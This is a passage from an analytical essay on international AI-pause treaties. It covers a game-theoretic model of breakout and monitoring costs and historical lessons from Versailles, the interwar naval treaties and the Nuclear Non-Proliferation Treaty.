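An agreement is much harder to reach when the rivals are closer. A follower that does its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and it benefits fully from each new chip. With as much compute as the leader, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two couldn't reach an agreement unless inspection became cheaper. If it cost half as much, they could, because they would need a window of only 3.45 months.

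If the two countries are exactly equal, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so cooperation depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, there is no agreement at Gan's price for monitoring. If it takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

The 12-month catch-up time may be too generous. Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company's catch-up time at six months, which is already below the 6.89-month minimum, so on Gan's other assumptions the treaty would fail on the day it began. To survive, it would need either much cheaper inspection or a larger gain from cooperating.

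How the countries would split control after a race also matters, because in this game the country that gains least from a treaty determines how long it can last. Gan's main example splits control equally, although a leader with a head start would probably win more. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the date would fall to month 10.8. At 60%, it would fall to month 2.9.

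Close rivals are dangerous in other models too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race in which states choose how much safety to sacrifice for a better chance of winning. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive. Learning a rival's capability makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but leads them to cut corners if they turn out to be close. The paper gives the example of Sputnik. President Eisenhower had given the speed of America's satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957 revealed how advanced the Soviet Union was. The United States then hurried, and had its own satellite in orbit four months later.

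Inspectors of an AI pause would make such discoveries even if nobody cheated. Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring, not the security risk of showing a rival what you have. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result also suggests that if the treaty collapsed, two countries that had learned they were nearly level might race more recklessly than before.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and he describes the dates as consequences of his assumptions, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The main result is easy to check by hand, but the simulations behind it are not. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output himself.

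Small changes in the invented values change the results a lot. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, mutual restraint is worth 4.3, a successful breakout 6.4 and a race 2.2. Both countries then gain more from cooperating, but the temptation to cheat grows even more. The critical window rises to 8.9 months and the date moves forward to about month 11. Other inputs matter less. Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Stretching that period from 18 months to 36 barely changes the date.

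Even where the conditions hold, both countries might still race. If each expects the other to cheat, waiting would bring S until inspectors discovered the breach, whereas advancing would bring R immediately. Both would therefore advance, and neither would regret its choice given what the other had done. They could break out on the same day even after signing the treaty and paying for the inspectors, because enough monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't make either government believe that the other will cooperate.

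Gan also has to define losing. In his game, a follower's breakout succeeds when it overtakes the frozen leader. But in his simulation, even a leader that waits out the whole three-year pause restarts with its accumulated chips and still finishes first, in month 39.6. The breakout would therefore matter only if a temporary lead were valuable, perhaps because the follower could use it to attack or make demands. If only finishing first counted, the follower would have little reason to cheat, and the agreement would be safer than the table suggests.

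The benefits of a pause are just as sensitive to assumptions. In the simulation, an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a two-year mutual pause cuts it to 7%. This assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes, for instance because it can then protect everyone from the other's AI. If the second country carries on and its AI remains dangerous, the risk after the same pause is 79%. That would leave a much smaller gain to offset the burdens of inspection.

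The game also uses much milder risks (10%, 20% and 40%) than the simulation, where a race carries an 80% risk and cooperation through the three-year pause only 2.3%. When Gan puts the simulation's figures into the game, the agreement doesn't hold at the start. With an 80% chance of disaster, a government that caught its rival cheating would gain only 0.4 from fighting for its share of control, less than the 0.6 in extra development costs. It would rather wait and hope, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. By month 10.4 the shrinking window has made monitoring too expensive, so the treaty is worth keeping for a little over four months.

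Gan also tests a lower risk, a 28% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. The threat to restart is then believable from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth less, and cooperation lasts only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 5.3. An agreement can therefore fail because the danger is too small to justify the expense, or because it is so great that nobody would dare to retaliate.

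The analysis so far covers only one decision at one review date. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, since a country that cheats today loses the benefit of future agreements. Private information and false findings could make it harder. These complications weaken Gan's dates more than his argument that, if a country's hidden ability to advance grows during a pause, the parties can't rely indefinitely on inspections that were fast enough at the start.

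### If governments disagree about the danger

Some writers think the prisoners' dilemma is the wrong model for the AI race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a country that could build superintelligence unopposed should hold back if the chance of doom exceeds W ÷ (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. Above it, the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion and calls the race a trust dilemma.

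Gan's example also becomes a stag hunt if the risk from a lone breakout is 35% instead of 20%. A successful cheat would then get 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from cooperating. Neither country would want to cheat on a rival that was keeping the treaty, so inspectors would only have to reassure each side that the other had stopped, though that is still demanding. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that would stop if and only if their rivals did, and finds that when they can't monitor one another perfectly, they end up in a war of attrition, with each holding out and hoping the others will give in.

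*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), also argues that fear can make restraint a matter of self-interest. It puts the chance that racing leads to catastrophe at 15%. Under its formulas, two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty will both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above that level, a joint pause is stable, but each country will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. From about 8.9 times, each would pause even if its rival raced.

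These results depend on what governments believe, and a government's estimates could differ a lot from a researcher's. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that a leader who hoped superintelligence would cure ageing might value winning very highly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation becomes more stable when countries think the downsides of advanced AI outweigh the advantage of being first. But Abraham, Kavner and Moon assume that both countries perceive the risks the same way. Gan makes the same assumption in his main example, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work.

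Gan's two conditions apply to each country separately, so disagreement about the risks could prevent a treaty. If one government accepts his risks of 10%, 20% and 40% but the other thinks each is half as large, then for the less worried government cooperation is worth 2.65, a successful breakout 3.7 and a race 1.6. That government would gain only 1.05 from a treaty compared with a race, and would be more tempted to cheat than the other. It would need a response window of 17.8 months, which neither country has even at the start. With the monitoring cost Gan assumes, there would be no agreement, no matter how worried the other government was.

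With a 12-month window, enough monitoring to deter the other side would cost the two countries about 3.1 in total, more than the 2.55 they would jointly gain from cooperating. The worried government could not fix this by offering to pay more than its share of the inspectors' bill. If monitoring cost half as much, the bill would be about 1.6, which their joint gain would cover. Cheaper inspection would therefore help even governments that never agreed about the danger.

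New evidence of danger would also help, if both governments believed it. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge requires that both sides are worried, that each knows the other is worried, and that each knows the other knows it. Speeches do little to establish this, because a government that planned to break the treaty would also have reason to sound alarmed. Its rival would then expect it to comply and might agree to fewer inspections.

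## What happened when arms limits were imposed or set at unequal levels?

Gan's two countries compare only payoffs. Real governments also care who wrote the limits and whether those limits rank them below a rival. After the First World War, the victors disarmed Germany on terms it had no part in drafting. Three years later, five naval powers negotiated a treaty that gave Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. Neither arrangement lasted beyond 1936, but Germany began evading its limits almost at once, while the naval powers mostly kept to theirs for over a decade.

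### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army, which had numbered more than five million, to 100,000 men. It abolished conscription and dissolved the general staff. Germany could keep six old battleships, six light cruisers and 24 smaller warships, but no submarines or air force. It could not make tanks, heavy artillery or poison gas. None of these limits had an end date.

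The Allies settled on the figure of 100,000 by bargaining among themselves. According to *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992), Britain wanted Germany to have a volunteer army, while France preferred conscripts. France gave way, and in return the Allies lowered the ceiling from 400,000 in several steps. They let Germany comment only on the finished draft. The German delegates offered to accept the main ideas if Germany could join the League of Nations at once, as an equal, and if other countries abolished conscription within two years. The U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army* records the Allies' reply that Germany had to disarm first and unconditionally, though they called this one of the "first steps" towards a general reduction of armaments. The general reduction never came, so German politicians could say for years that the Allies had broken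 their side of the bargain.

The Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, and Germany had to pay for them. The cost was about 29 million gold marks, according to figures in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. Many people who held weapons refused to cooperate. Richard Shuster's *German Disarmament After World War I* (2006) nevertheless argues that the inspectors destroyed Germany's ability to threaten Europe, contrary to the common view that the effort failed.

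The air inspectors left Germany in 1922, except for a small committee. The naval inspectors left in 1924 and the army inspectors in January 1927. Marshal Foch, the French commander, announced that Germany had fully complied. TIME's *International Momentous Transition* said that this was untrue and that Foch knew it, but also that Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe. The League took over responsibility for supervision. In March 1931 the Allied ambassadors who oversaw the treaty were still dissatisfied with the state of the German army and police.

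The inspectors had no right to enter the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty and wanted it overturned. Ian Ona Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* (2024) describes how the German army used this gap. In 1921 it set up a secret office to help German arms firms work on Soviet territory. From 1922 it put money into an aircraft factory outside Moscow and a chemical weapons complex near Samara. In 1925 it leased an airbase at Lipetsk, where hundreds of German pilots, mechanics and observers served over the next three years. It ordered prototypes from six of Germany's seven remaining aircraft makers to test there. German chemists posing as employees of a "Society for Agricultural Products" went to Moscow to test ways of spraying poison gas from aircraft.

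The Soviet Union got German technology in exchange. Johnson writes that by the eve of the Second World War, most Soviet production of tanks and chemical weapons depended on factories that German firms had built, managed or equipped. The Allies' disarmament of Germany had therefore helped to arm another hostile power, the Soviet Union.

All of this preserved the skills and designs that Germany would need to rearm quickly, which in Gan's terms shortened the response window, though it did not give Germany an army that could fight France in the 1920s. The treaty also left Germany's military budget uncontrolled, although Foch had wanted to control it. Tanner says Germany used this freedom to invest heavily in military research.

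In March 1935, two years after Hitler took power, Germany announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, though the Treaty of Versailles allowed only ten. The League's Council condemned the move, with only Denmark abstaining. Two months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35% as large as its own, with submarines at up to 45%. The U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses* notes that this contradicted limits still legally in force for the other parties, and that Germany had been building regardless for several years. Britain evidently preferred a limit Germany had accepted to one it was ignoring. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, when the German surface fleet was still far below the 35% ceiling.

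### The Washington and London treaties

The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), usually called the Washington Naval Treaty, stopped a building race among countries that had won World War I together. It covered capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, added smaller warships.

| Limit in tons | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
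|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships each in 1922, but stayed out of the 1930 limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The five powers also agreed not to build capital ships for ten years, apart from a few agreed exceptions, and in London they extended the pause to the end of 1936.

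They also gave up ships they already had. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), a presentation by naval wargamers, puts the total to be scrapped at over 1.6 million tons, three times what the United States was allowed to keep. Some were nearly new. The American battleship *Washington*, launched in September 1921, was still unfinished when the navy sank it as a target in 1924.

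The negotiators made exceptions to get the treaty signed. Japan refused to scrap its new battleship *Mutsu*. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a history blog, Japan kept the ship and scrapped more of its older ones, the United States finished two battleships that were over 90% complete, and Britain, which had none under construction, was allowed to build two new ones. The three countries also agreed not to add fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. This mattered a great deal to Japan because, without strong bases in the Philippines or Guam, the American fleet would have had to fight at the end of a very long supply line.

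No inspectors checked compliance with these limits. Each government reported the "standard displacement" of its own new ships, meaning their weight when ready for sea, excluding fuel and reserve boiler water. Several governments reported false figures. Italy declared its *Zara*-class cruisers at the permitted 10,000 tons, although they displaced more than 11,000. Japan announced the *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons and built much heavier ships. Germany, under its later agreements with Britain, declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons and built it at more than 41,000. Breaking the weight limits gave these countries better ships, but the five powers still kept to the agreed number of capital ships. An extra battleship would have been hard to hide because it took years to build in a shipyard that foreign visitors could see.

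Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the Washington treaty relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist. He calls it a relative success but notes that several parties violated its spirit and some violated its terms.

### Where the competition went

In 1922 the five powers limited the size of a cruiser to 10,000 tons and its guns to 8 inches, but not the number of cruisers each navy could have. All five were soon building cruisers up to the permitted size. In 1927 the United States called a conference in Geneva to limit numbers too. France and Italy declined to attend. Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its trade routes, the United States wanted fewer, heavier ones, and the talks broke down.

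When the London treaty finally capped cruisers, it separated heavy from light by gun size. Japan had used up its heavy allowance, so it gave the *Mogami* class 6.1-inch guns, the largest a light cruiser could carry, on mountings that could also take 8-inch guns. The navy made the switch after the treaty lapsed. The treaty exempted warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan tried to fit a destroyer's weapons into boats of that size. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, was so top-heavy that it capsized in a storm in 1934, killing most of the crew.

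Something similar happened with aircraft carriers. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, carriers lighter than 10,000 tons did not count towards the 1922 totals. Japan began a small carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to exploit this, but the London treaty closed the gap before the ship was finished. The Washington treaty also let countries finish some unwanted capital ships as carriers. Japan converted two hulls, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

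The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany to replace its old battleships with ships of up to 10,000 tons, on the assumption that nobody could build a dangerous battleship that small. German designers got around the limit by welding the hull and saving weight elsewhere. The State Department describes the resulting "pocket battleship", first launched in 1931, as comparable in striking power to a real battleship.

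All these evasions were slower or more expensive than building what the navies wanted, so the caps had some effect. But engineers turned to whatever each cap left just outside its limits, and negotiators needed eight years to close the largest gap, on cruisers. A delay that long would matter far more if AI developers responded to a cap on training by putting their effort into inference and algorithms.

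### Was the ratio bad for Japan?

Japan did well relative to the size of its economy. When talks began, it had 55% as many capital ships as the United States, but its GDP was only 18% as large. If ships cost both countries the same, Japan would have had to spend more than three times as large a share of its income as the United States to keep a fleet 60% as big. No Japanese government could have sustained that spending against a serious American building programme. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, saw that limits could help Japan by making the Americans shrink the fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific.

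His chief naval aide, Katō Kanji (no relation), also recognized America's industrial strength but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought war with the United States was inevitable and that, once it began, no treaty would stop American industry from turning out ships indefinitely. So he believed Japan needed as many ships as possible on the first day, and he wanted at least 70%. A limit of 60% was a good deal for someone who hoped to avoid war, but Katō Kanji expected one and saw the limit as a handicap Japan had accepted voluntarily.

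The aide's view gained ground in the navy, and it fitted other Japanese grievances. In 1919 the Western powers had refused to include a racial equality clause in the peace treaties, and in 1924 the United States passed an immigration law aimed at the Japanese. Johnson cites a Japanese writer of the time who blamed these rebuffs and the naval ratio for turning Japan against collective diplomacy.

Concessions did little to reduce opposition in Japan. As the table shows, the London treaty allowed Japan more than 60% of the American allowance in every new category except heavy cruisers. Japan's total across the four categories was just under 70% of the American one, roughly what the naval staff had demanded in 1921. The staff still objected because it wanted 70% in heavy cruisers too, and nationalists accused the government of overriding the navy. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime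 minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of the wound the next year.

In 1931 Japanese army officers seized Manchuria without their government's consent. The following year naval officers assassinated another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, who had tried to control the military. By 1934 Japan was demanding naval equality with Britain and the United States. They refused, and that December Japan gave notice that it would end both naval treaties in two years, the earliest date the Washington treaty allowed.

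The limits then broke down quickly. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 that restricted the size of ships but not their number. In 1938 they concluded that Japan, which would not tell them what it was building, had exceeded 35,000 tons, so they raised their own maximum to 45,000. The *Yamato*, the ship they were worried about, displaced about 64,000 tons when built.

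### Inequality, imposition, enforcement or ambition

Unequal limits alone don't explain why the naval treaty system collapsed. France and Italy were allowed only a third of the American tonnage, and Italy under Mussolini had little respect for the post-war order, but neither gave notice that it would leave before Japan, which had a better ratio, did so. Japan had resented that ratio for twelve years, so resentment can't explain why it left in 1934 rather than 1924. Between those dates, officers who expected a war had become more powerful than politicians who hoped to avoid one.

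The case against imposed limits is stronger. Germany was looking for ways around Versailles within two years of signing it, under a democratic government and long before Hitler. Tanner thinks such arrangements cannot become lasting agreements because they are coercive, but his own volume includes Finland as a counterexample. Finland had to accept military limits in its 1947 peace treaty and shed the last of them only in 1990. It stretched the wording to buy some forbidden aircraft and missiles, but it never repudiated the treaty. Finland bordered the Soviet Union, which was willing and able to insist on the limits, whereas by 1935 nobody was prepared to use force to keep Germany disarmed.

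Weak enforcement therefore mattered, but better inspectors would not have solved the problem, because the Allies knew in 1927 that Germany had not fully complied and withdrew the commission anyway. A chapter in *Peacemaking and International Order after the First World War* traces the problem to British and French disagreement about the purpose of disarmament, and Johnson adds that in the early 1920s British planners were making contingency plans for a war with France. Governments this suspicious of each other could hardly act together when Germany openly broke the rules.

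Changed aims best explain the final break in both countries, but they don't explain the secret work at Lipetsk, which began when Germany's leaders wanted to recover lost ground and had no immediate plan to fight. The treaty's terms and the way the Allies imposed them explain that work better. But Germany had also lost territory and owed reparations, and nobody can separate its anger about territory and reparations from its anger about the limits on its army.

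No one can know whether Japan would have stayed in the naval treaties if Britain and the United States had granted it equality. A larger fleet might have satisfied the moderates, or it might have made the war party more confident. The comparison with AI has a further weakness, since the naval powers could do without inspectors only because the ships they most wanted to limit were enormous and took years to build. A secret overrun of 15% did not decide the balance between two fleets, but it could matter a great deal if it carried an AI system past a threshold that nobody had identified in advance.

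## What does the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty show about unequal obligations?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is far more unequal than the 60% limit on battleships that Japan accepted for twelve years. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other country that joins. Nearly every country has still joined, and only one has announced its withdrawal.

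China's first nuclear test in 1964 surprised both the United States and the Soviet Union, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The surprise made the two rivals want the treaty, and they worked together to keep other countries from following China.

### The bargain, article by article

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Only the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet the definition, and no other country ever can. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

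Under Article II, the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help making them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that this material stays in peaceful use. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept any safeguards. Every party must refuse to supply nuclear material, or the specialised equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply.

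In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties that have the technology agree to share it. Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical targets, and nobody inspects the results. A non-nuclear-weapon state that builds a bomb has plainly broken Article II, while a nuclear-weapon state can keep thousands of warheads for decades and still claim that it is willing to negotiate.

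Article X lets any party leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing party must explain those events to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, but it alone decides whether they are serious enough. Amending the treaty is much harder than leaving it, because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. Any one of the five can therefore block it.

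### The record

In 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. China tested a bomb before the treaty existed, and Israel is widely believed to have built its first weapons before then. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, left and then tested a bomb. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

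Several countries have given up nuclear weapons or programmes to build them. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia and joined as non-nuclear-weapon states. Libya gave up a secret programme in 2003, and IAEA inspectors oversaw the dismantling. Nobody has a reliable total of abandoned programmes, because governments hid many of them and historians disagree about when a research project becomes a weapons programme.

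The nuclear-armed states have kept their side of the bargain less well. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. The total peaked at around 70,000 in the 1980s, but most of the reduction since then came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War. Several countries are now adding to their stocks.

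### How much did the treaty cause?

NTI, a group that campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Sceptics reply that countries joined because they didn't want nuclear weapons anyway. Sweden dropped its plans for a bomb in the 1960s, partly because its armed forces preferred to spend the money on other things. South Korea gave up a programme in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which defended the country and could withhold help with nuclear power. In cases like these, cost, alliances and threats might have kept countries from building nuclear weapons even without a treaty.

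Statistical studies have not settled whether the treaty reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that of 13 quantitative studies, six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched members with similar countries that had not joined. They estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members.

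The method can match countries only on traits researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to look uninterested. Such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Still, membership was not randomly assigned, so the treaty's true effect may be impossible to measure.

The argument that the treaty has had some effect rests more on how it works than on the statistics. Inspections exposed parts of the North Korean and Iranian programmes that might otherwise have stayed secret for longer. The treaty itself has no means of punishing anyone, but other governments could then respond with sanctions or threats. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two scholars cited by CSIS, argue that the treaty worked during the Cold War because the two superpowers colluded to restrain their own allies. That can't be the whole explanation, since France, China,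 Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War ended. But their argument suggests that if the United States and China agreed to a cap on AI, their willingness to pressure their allies could matter as much as the text of the agreement.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Until 1991 the IAEA in practice checked only what a country declared. Each government listed its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors counted the material, put seals on containers and installed cameras. Iraq, a party to the treaty, passed these inspections while running a secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex that inspectors visited regularly.

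Iraq's nuclear weapons programme came to light only after the country invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kg that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Some experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

The IAEA's governing board responded by affirming that inspectors must check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can choose to accept. Those that do must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. They must also admit inspectors to more places at short notice, often 24 hours, and let them take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

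By 2021, 133 countries had concluded an Additional Protocol, which allows better inspections, but dozens of the treaty's parties had not. Syria was among them, and the IAEA largely missed the reactor Syria was building at al-Kibar until Israel bombed it in 2007. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out any additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarming. The treaty's unequal obligations had given Brazil a reason, or at least an excuse, to refuse better inspections.

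The Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. In Gan's main example, an AI pause stops being worthwhile after 19 months, so its inspectors would need the power to search for undeclared sites from the start.

### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to see two suspected waste sites. In March 1993 North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, effective the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Finke notes that North Korea blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. Many governments have never accepted that the withdrawal was valid, so some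 counts give 190 parties and others 191.

North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. CSIS observes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is a real achievement, but the treaty also has a weakness. A country can build reactors and learn to handle plutonium as a member, with the encouragement of Article IV, and then leave under Article X without any treaty obligation to give back what it acquired.

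An AI treaty that left data centres running would be even more vulnerable to withdrawal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea took nearly four years after withdrawing to test a nuclear weapon, but a country with its data centres intact could start a forbidden training run on the day it left.

### The quarrel over disarmament

The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it permanently or for one or more fixed periods. That decision, in 1995, gave the non-nuclear-weapon states leverage that they would never have again. Indonesia, Nigeria and some others favoured renewable fixed terms, which would have let them demand progress on disarmament at each renewal. The United States and its allies lobbied for a permanent treaty. South Africa helped broker a compromise in which the conference made the treaty permanent and agreed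 to stronger reviews and a set of disarmament goals, including a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, so that opponents would not have to endorse the decision. According to the official wording, reproduced by America's Best History, the treaty shall continue indefinitely "as a majority exists among States party to the Treaty" for doing so. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect. The Middle East zone has not been created, and the United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review conference over a proposed meeting to discuss it.

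Many non-nuclear-weapon states eventually sought a different treaty, and in 2017 they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone on the same terms. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. The new treaty is fairer than the NPT, but it has not eliminated any warheads.

The parties to the NPT review it about every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus. They last agreed on one in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026), and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded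 nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

Observers disagree about how much of the failure to blame on Iran. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) sees a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and again in 2022, when Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, Wan (2026) thinks this explanation hides the draft's shortcomings.

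The drafting history supports Wan. The first draft criticised the expansion of arsenals and called for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which had expired in February. It also said that the NPT's indefinite extension did not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. The final version dropped all of this and called on the nuclear-weapon states for little more than dialogue. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments, even though they were accusing one another of arms build-ups at the same conference. Without the clause on Iran, the parties might have adopted a document, but it would have committed the five to very little.

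*A Broken Bargain?*, a commentary from the British think tank BASIC, describes demands for restraint that "travel only in one direction" and warns that the treaty is losing political legitimacy even though it is still legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their obligations if the five neglected their own.

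Most non-nuclear-weapon states have so far kept their obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Only North Korea has left, probably because a country that gives up the bomb also gains when its neighbours do. If it left, its neighbours might reconsider, and it would lose much of its access to foreign nuclear technology. Resentment of the treaty's unequal obligations has done more to hinder efforts to improve the treaty than to drive countries out. The NPT can survive that because its central rule doesn't need to change. An AI cap would be more vulnerable, because the parties may have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve. If non-nuclear-weapon states had been asked to accept a stricter Article II each year, many would surely have refused long ago.

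### Are AI chips like uranium?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that is one of the most direct copies of the NPT. The agreement would deny the most advanced AI chips to countries that did not join, and an international AI agency would monitor compliance, as the IAEA does for the NPT.

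*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that chips, like nuclear material, are expensive, countable, made by few suppliers, and have both civilian and military uses. But chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border won't find them. Hatz also points to a danger with no nuclear equivalent, the release of a trained model. Stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

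The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is also much more stable than the amount of compute needed for AI. Better bomb designs need somewhat less uranium, but the IAEA can use 25 kg as its benchmark for decades. If that amount fell threefold every year, as the amount of compute may, less than 1 kg would be enough after three years, and uranium that was harmless when a country declared it would become dangerous while in storage.

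Article IV would be hard to copy because it depends on telling peaceful uses from military ones. Inspectors can do this fairly well with uranium by measuring how enriched it is. Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains up to about 5% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons need around 90%. No instrument can show whether a chip is being used by a hospital or to train a forbidden model, although Hatz cites research on making permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. The distinction also leaves out much of what the drafters fear, because a company might build, for entirely peaceful purposes, a superintelligence that nobody could control.

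Private firms complicate the analogy further. Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes of the 1960s, and the NPT left the nuclear power industry free to grow. CSIS notes that power companies may press their governments to comply, since a breach could disrupt their business. A cap on AI would stop frontier companies from building the product they most want to build, so they have more reason to lobby against it. Companies that only sell services based on existing models might behave more like the power companies, if the treaty let them continue.

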